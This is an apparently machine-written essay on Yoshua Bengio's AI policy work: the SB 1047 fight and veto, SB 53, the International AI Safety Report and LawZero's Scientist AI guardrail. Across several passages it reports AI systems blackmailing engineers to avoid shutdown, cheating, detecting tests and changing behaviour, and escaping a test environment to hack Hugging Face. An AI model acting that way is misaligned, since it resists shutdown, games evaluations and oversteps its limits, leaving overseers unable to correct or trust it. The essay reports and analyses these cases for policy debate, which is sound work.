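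Li's first complaint was that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable along with the culprit, although no developer, least of all a "budding" coder, can predict every use. Bengio replied that governments already regulate cars, electrical appliances and buildings for safety, which does not really answer her point about misuse by strangers. The bill's text answers it better, because misuse alone was not a violation. The attorney general would have to show that the developer had broken the law's requirements, for example by failing to take reasonable care. A budding coder would also not have reached the bill's $100 million threshold for training spending. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* adds that ordinary negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out what that meant. Li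 was right that a careless developer could be liable for harm someone else had inflicted, and the bill voided contract terms that tried to shift this liability onto users.

Li's second complaint was that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, since programmers would not build on software that someone might delete. She was wrong about the bill. Bengio replied that developers had to be able to shut down only models under their own control, and that the drafters had made this exception so that open-source developers could comply. The final text contains the exception and, according to TIME, so did the version in circulation when Li wrote. Her worry still applied in one narrow case, because operators of very large computing clusters had to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, whatever those customers were running.

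The main difficulty for open-weight models was the bill's requirement that developers take reasonable care to ensure that people could not modify their models to cause catastrophic harm. The bill's definition of modification included removing safeguards. Since published weights cannot be recalled, a company would have had to be confident before release that its model was safe enough without them. No company could have that confidence about a sufficiently dangerous model, so the law would have forbidden its release.

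Bengio more or less admitted this when he wrote that, for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". So Li's third complaint, that academics would lose models to study, had some merit. She conceded that universities would not be training covered models themselves, but they depend on companies' open releases, and the bill might eventually have stopped some of those. Bengio thought the bill was worth this loss, and Li did not say how she would handle a model that was too dangerous to publish.

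As an example, Bengio described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. SB 1047 would not have prevented this, because the bill covered no model then in existence and dealt only with harm on the scale of mass casualties. Li had made a related objection, that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, which Bengio did not answer.

He also wrote that society cannot let corporations "grade their own homework", though he praised the bill in the same article for relying on self-assessment. The yearly outside audit partly resolves this tension, because someone other than the company would have checked its self-assessment.

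### The quarrel around him on X

There is no known X post by Bengio about the bill, though he may well have shared the letter and the article there. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a long roundup of the debate on the forum LessWrong, quotes posts by more than a dozen people but mentions Bengio only for a Bloomberg interview in which he warned that time was running out. He also recorded a podcast with Wiener, according to the Future of Life Institute's *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk*.

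The debate cut across party lines, and AI companies disagreed with each other. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got many of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but did not endorse it. One opponent responded by calling for a boycott of Anthropic, in a post that drew more than 600,000 views. Elon Musk, who had his own AI company, said it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill.

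LeCun opposed SB 1047 from early on. Lovely (2024), writing in The Nation, quoted him asking whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". His best-known post came in September, after more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill and Hinton endorsed their letter. As VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown Yann LeCun slams California's SB 1047* reports, LeCun wrote on X that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naïveté about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

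His post targeted the employees, not Bengio. The forecast behind it has held up poorly. The employees had warned of cyberattacks, among other risks, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says that within two years AI models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

Ng wrote in TIME that the bill made the mistake of regulating "a general purpose technology rather than applications of that technology", an objection that did not depend on a forecast. LeCun had made a similar distinction between products and research in 2023. The argument is strong where the danger comes from a particular use, such as a medical device, because a regulator can inspect the device. It is weaker for a system that can cause harm before anyone sells it as a product, which was one of the cases the bill's supporters had in mind.

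### The vote and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom had until the end of September to decide. He said in an interview that with such a bill it depended "on who the last person on the call was".

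Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated reasons were mostly about the bill's design. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, he also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He also said it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

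Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The criticism is fair but not decisive, since Newsom could consistently hold that size was the wrong thing to measure. The law he signed a year later weakens that defence more than Wiener's reply does, because it also singled out the largest developers.

Senator Scott Wiener's office cited Bengio's Fortune article in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. In the statement, Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of companies whose voluntary promises nobody could enforce. Ng celebrated the veto in *A victory for innovation and open source*, where he welcomed the governor's demand for evidence and thanked LeCun and others for helping to defeat the bill. The legislature could have overridden Newsom with a two-thirds vote in each house,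 but the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that.

### SB 53 and after

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In their final report, in June 2025, they endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders check them.

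Senator Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that advice. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it protected whistleblowers. It left out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its annual audits. Wiener's office stressed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI, although the attorney general could fine companies for breaking its rules.

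Bengio supported the new bill, SB 53, even though it fell below the bare minimum set out in his 2024 letter. In a press release from Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, he cited recent evidence that frontier models would resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid shutdown or reach other goals, and said that SB 53 would let California take "a step towards addressing" such harms. He presumably judged that a weak law was better than none, and by then Congress had considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years.

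Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) includes a joint statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes that the law moved California towards their principles. Bengio and Li, who had argued over SB 1047 in Fortune, had now both spoken well of its successor. Others thought the law conceded too much. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed the range of people it protected.

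SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill. SB 1047 might well have covered the incident, because it required companies to report a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, as long as this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have contested only that last condition with much hope of success. The hack also counts against Ng's idea of regulating only applications, since the models did the damage during testing.

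OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's August 2026 report, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Ziosi and colleagues, who include Cuéllar and are broadly sympathetic to SB 53, call it a "critical first step" but want the state to receive more information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. California has also begun to restore independent AI audits, which SB 53 left out. In 2026 it adopted what the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

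## Publicizing the International AI Safety Report and LawZero, 2025

While campaigning for SB 1047, Bengio was chairing an international review of AI science that made no policy recommendations. In 2025 he publicized its findings, founded the research nonprofit LawZero and kept campaigning for new rules. Most surviving copies of his posts from that year come from Bluesky.

### The report and its updates

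The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN backed the report, and Bengio became its chair. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.

Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, summarizes the interim version, which he delivered at a summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. More than 70 experts contributed, including 32 whom the countries had nominated and 26 senior advisers. They sorted the risks into three groups:

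- malicious use, such as scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons
- malfunctions, from biased or unreliable products to loss of control
- systemic risks, such as lost jobs, concentrated markets and environmental damage.

The International AI Safety Report found that methods for reducing these risks existed but all had limitations. It left open how fast AI would progress, since the trends could flatten at any moment or speed up if AI began to accelerate AI research. Bengio wrote that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested".

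The first full report came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It kept the three groups of risks and highlighted AI agents as a development for policymakers to watch. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had joined the report's backers.

Accounts of who wrote the report differ slightly. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) mentions 96 experts "nominated by" the countries and organizations that backed it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as 100 and explains that each backer nominated one representative to an advisory panel. That makes 33 nominees, so governments did not pick most of the contributors. The experts, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content, though the British government supplied the secretariat.

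Two shorter Key Updates followed, on 15 October and 25 November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) repeats that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". A second full report, for which 29 nations nominated representatives, appeared in February 2026.

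### From report to thread

Bengio introduced the January report on Bluesky in a 21-post thread, six posts of which are available in a public copy. Most of the six present one finding with one example or number. In the fifth post, he wrote that capabilities had risen rapidly and gave the example that models matched human experts on PhD-level science questions. In the ninth, he noted that researchers disagree about whether scaling will fix AI's remaining weaknesses, and added that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4.

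The fourteenth post is about open-weight models, the subject of Bengio's quarrel with LeCun. It describes their benefits for transparency and research, then the difficulty of stopping misuse. It gives no sign that Bengio had compared releasing such models to handing out dangerous weapons. In the sixth post, he did go beyond the report by describing results from two models, o3 and R1, that appeared after the report's writing period ended.

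He wrote a ten-part thread on the first Key Update. Only the opening post is available, again from Bluesky, though he may have posted the thread on X too. That post gives the reason for the update, "AI is evolving too quickly for an annual report to suffice," but none of its findings.

An article from the same day is a better guide to how he condensed the document. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote it for Transformer, a news site about AI. (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 report.) They relied heavily on before-and-after comparisons:

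| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from over 100 fields | about 5% correct | about 25% |
| FrontierMath, problems that take experts hours or days | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | about 75% | 85% |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time | about 40 minutes | over 2 hours |
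| Real software vulnerabilities exploited at the first attempt | under 10% | almost 30% |

These gains came mostly from training models to reason step by step and did not require much larger training runs. The article also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon.

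The three writers also acknowledged that AI succeeded less than 40% of the time at simulated customer service, that its effect on total employment was limited, and that developers sometimes tune models to do well on tests in ways that don't carry over to real work. Some models could also detect when researchers were testing them and changed their behaviour, which makes other test results harder to trust.

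The forecast is the weakest part of their argument. They reasoned that because cleverer training had produced the gains, more such techniques probably remained to be found, and people might need to "brace for impact". One technique's success is weak evidence that others will follow, but the progress of AI agents during 2026 still confirmed the forecast.

### Chair and campaigner

Bengio knew that his two roles could get mixed up. On 28 June 2024, five weeks after the interim report, he spoke at a European AI conference in Helsinki. On three pages of his slides, *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects* (Bengio, 2024), he put a "Report conclusion" at the top and a "Personal conclusion" underneath.

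The first of these slides gave the report's conclusion that the timeline is uncertain and dangerous AI could come soon. Bengio's own conclusion was that governments should follow the precautionary principle and agree internationally on risk thresholds. The second slide began with the finding that tests can miss a dangerous capability and that no current method guarantees safety. He concluded that society should "invest massively" in AI that is safe by design. The third slide described how competition between developers led to a race to the bottom on safety. He wanted treaties that inspectors could verify, partly through features built into computer hardware.

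This is an honest approach, because anyone in the audience could accept the finding and reject the remedy. But the top halves of the slides are not quite neutral. In his blog summary he wrote that progress might plateau or accelerate, while on the slide he mentioned only that dangerous AI "could be soon". Slides have to be short, and he may have thought the possibility of a plateau went without saying, but it was also the possibility that helped his case least.

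In 2025 Bengio used one Bluesky account for both jobs. On 10 July he announced that he had co-written the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers of frontier models comply with the AI Act. On 22 October, a week after the first Key Update, he linked to a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and wrote that the public needed "a much stronger say". On 6 November he called liability insurance for AI developers "an option worth considering". On 25 November, as chair, he shared the second Key Update, on managing AI risk.

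None of this broke the rule, which applies to the report and not to its chair. It would also be hard to find a chair who knows the subject and has no opinions about it. But someone who hears that 30 governments back Bengio's report may assume that they also back his proposals, and a government that dislikes the proposals may start to distrust the report. The large number of independent contributors protects the text from his opinions fairly well, but it doesn't change how people interpret his own statements.

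Bengio has continued to separate his own views from his role as the report's chair, at least in interviews. When Transformer spoke to him about the 2026 report, he stepped out of that role to predict that countries would see an international agreement as in their rational interest. He did the same when asked whether anyone would solve alignment in time ("I really don't know"). He was less careful when he said that the slow progress on managing risk "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which is a call for them to act, though not a very specific one.

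Bengio's personal conclusion, on his second slide, called for massive investment in safe-by-design AI, and his last slide advertised jobs for researchers. A year later he was running an organization devoted to that approach while chairing a review of technical safeguards. This raises a different problem, because his research programme needed donors even though he had no shares to profit from.

### The launch of LawZero

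Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025. "Today marks a big milestone for me," he wrote in the Bluesky post that he pinned to his profile. He described a safe-by-design approach that could speed up scientific discovery and protect people from the dangers of AI agents.

In its announcement, LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that frontier models were developing "deception, self-preservation, and goal misalignment". Bengio said the project grew out of the change in his research in 2023, and called it his team's "constructive response". LawZero had more than 15 researchers and started inside Mila, which remained its operating partner. Bengio planned to step down as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on LawZero, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

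SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that LawZero launched with about $30 million in donations. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt; and the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which both fund work on catastrophic AI risk. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the sum at $40 million. Be Giant is a Canadian publication, so this figure is probably in Canadian dollars, which would make the two amounts roughly equal.

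LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that neither markets nor governments could pressure it into compromising on safety. That choice follows from Bengio's view of AI companies. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that many leaders of AI labs share his concerns but believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He attributed this belief to "motivated cognition", which he had earlier recognized in himself.

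### Why remove the goals?

Scientist AI is LawZero's main project. The case for it starts from Bengio's 2023 argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect itself. By 2025 Bengio could also cite experiments, including an Anthropic test in which the company's model Claude tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down.

He thinks ordinary training can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers first train a model to imitate the writing of people, who have goals such as staying alive. They then reward it for results, such as finishing a task or satisfying a user. If misleading the user earns the reward more often, training reinforces it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) identifies both imitation and optimizing for outcomes as ways a system can quietly become goal-directed. In September 2026 Bengio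 pointed to agents that had coordinated on goals "nobody had specified", such as launching cyberattacks.

Bengio's remedy separates the three things an agent needs, which are intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness. He wants to keep the intelligence, restrict the actions and remove the goals. LawZero claims that understanding, however deep, can be separated from "preference over how the world unfolds". The rest of the proposal depends on that claim, which is plausible for people at least. A virologist can understand an epidemic equally well whether she hopes to stop it or to spread it.

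### Training a predictor

A chatbot learns which words are likely to come next, and then which answers people like, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to explain what it observes. If the training data included a post declaring a certain drug safe, an AI trained to imitate the data would learn to write similar posts. A Scientist AI would try to explain why the post was written, considering both that the drug may be safe and that the writer may sell it.

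The design that Bengio's team set out in early 2025 has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight, which is higher if the theory was plausible to begin with and if it predicts the data well. To answer a question, the system averages over the theories:

P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory).

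This is a computational version of Bengio's August 2023 advice to his fellow researchers to weigh every view that fits the facts. There are far too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. A good deal could go wrong in that approximation, because the network's answers may not be honest even if the formula's exact answers would be.

### Checking an agent's actions

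Such a predictor could work as a guardrail for AI agents that others have built. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and block it if the estimate is above a limit that people have set.

For example, an agent might propose deleting old files from a hospital's computers. Under one theory, with a weight of 0.9, nobody uses the files, and the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under another, with a weight of 0.1, a patient-monitoring program still reads them, and the chance is 20%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2%, so with a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that used only the theory with the higher weight would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it.

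Small risks add up, so the limit has to be set carefully. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, every action passes the 1% test, yet the chance of at least one harm is over 99%. The guardrail would have to evaluate whole plans, or use a far lower limit and block a lot of useful work. Somebody also has to define harm, and an agent could look for loopholes in the definition, as Bengio had warned in July 2024. His best answer is that the guardrail can treat the definition's meaning as uncertain, as it treats everything else, and can block an action that counts as harmful on any reasonably likely reading.

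### LeCun's objection

In February 2026 LeCun and Bengio argued about the idea on Facebook. LeCun, who had long wanted to control AI by giving it objectives and building in guardrails, objected that no system is useful without an objective.

One answer in Bengio's published descriptions of Scientist AI is that "objective" can mean either the measure used to train a system or a goal the system itself has. Under this distinction, LeCun is right that training a predictor requires an objective, namely accuracy, but wrong that the trained system must have goals. A weather model trained for accuracy has no preference about the weather, and people find it useful because they have goals of their own.

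The distinction holds less firmly when a model's predictions can affect events. If a widely trusted model forecasts a bank run, the forecast may cause one. If developers reward a model for being right, it could learn to make its predictions come true. Training on questions whose answers are already fixed avoids this, because the model's predictions can't affect those answers. LawZero would still have to show that a system trained this way stays indifferent to outcomes when it answers questions about the future. It published a mathematical safety case in July 2026, in the paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

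LeCun's objection is stronger as a point about demand. Companies want software that books flights and writes code, and a pure predictor does neither. Bengio has since moved some way towards this view. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he argued that developers could turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If that works, it answers the objection about usefulness, but it also brings back an AI that acts, which he had set out to remove. Much more would then depend on the guarantees than with a system that only answered questions.

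### LawZero in 2026

By January 2026 Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin", he told Goldman, and he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He acknowledged that few others who worry about catastrophic risk agreed. He accepted that a safe method could still become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands, and LawZero appointed a board partly to prevent that. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. Its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group that advised California after the SB 1047 veto.

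Wiblin told Bengio that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as on paper. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. The second criticism is harder for him to answer, since his own argument for urgency supports it. He hopes to finish "in a reasonable number of years", before misaligned agents cause terrible problems, but OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face by July 2026.

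Nvidia, the chipmaker, donated computing resources to LawZero in July. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. News reports often failed to mention that this figure was a maximum. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) converts it to US$216 million, about seven times the donations at the launch. In an interview the day before the announcement, Bengio again called for treaties to govern AI.

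LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Taking government money is in tension with LawZero's wish to be insulated from governments. LawZero wants AI to be a global public good, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". Those aims are compatible as long as LawZero shares its results, but would conflict if it built something that worked and one of its funders wanted to keep it within its own borders.
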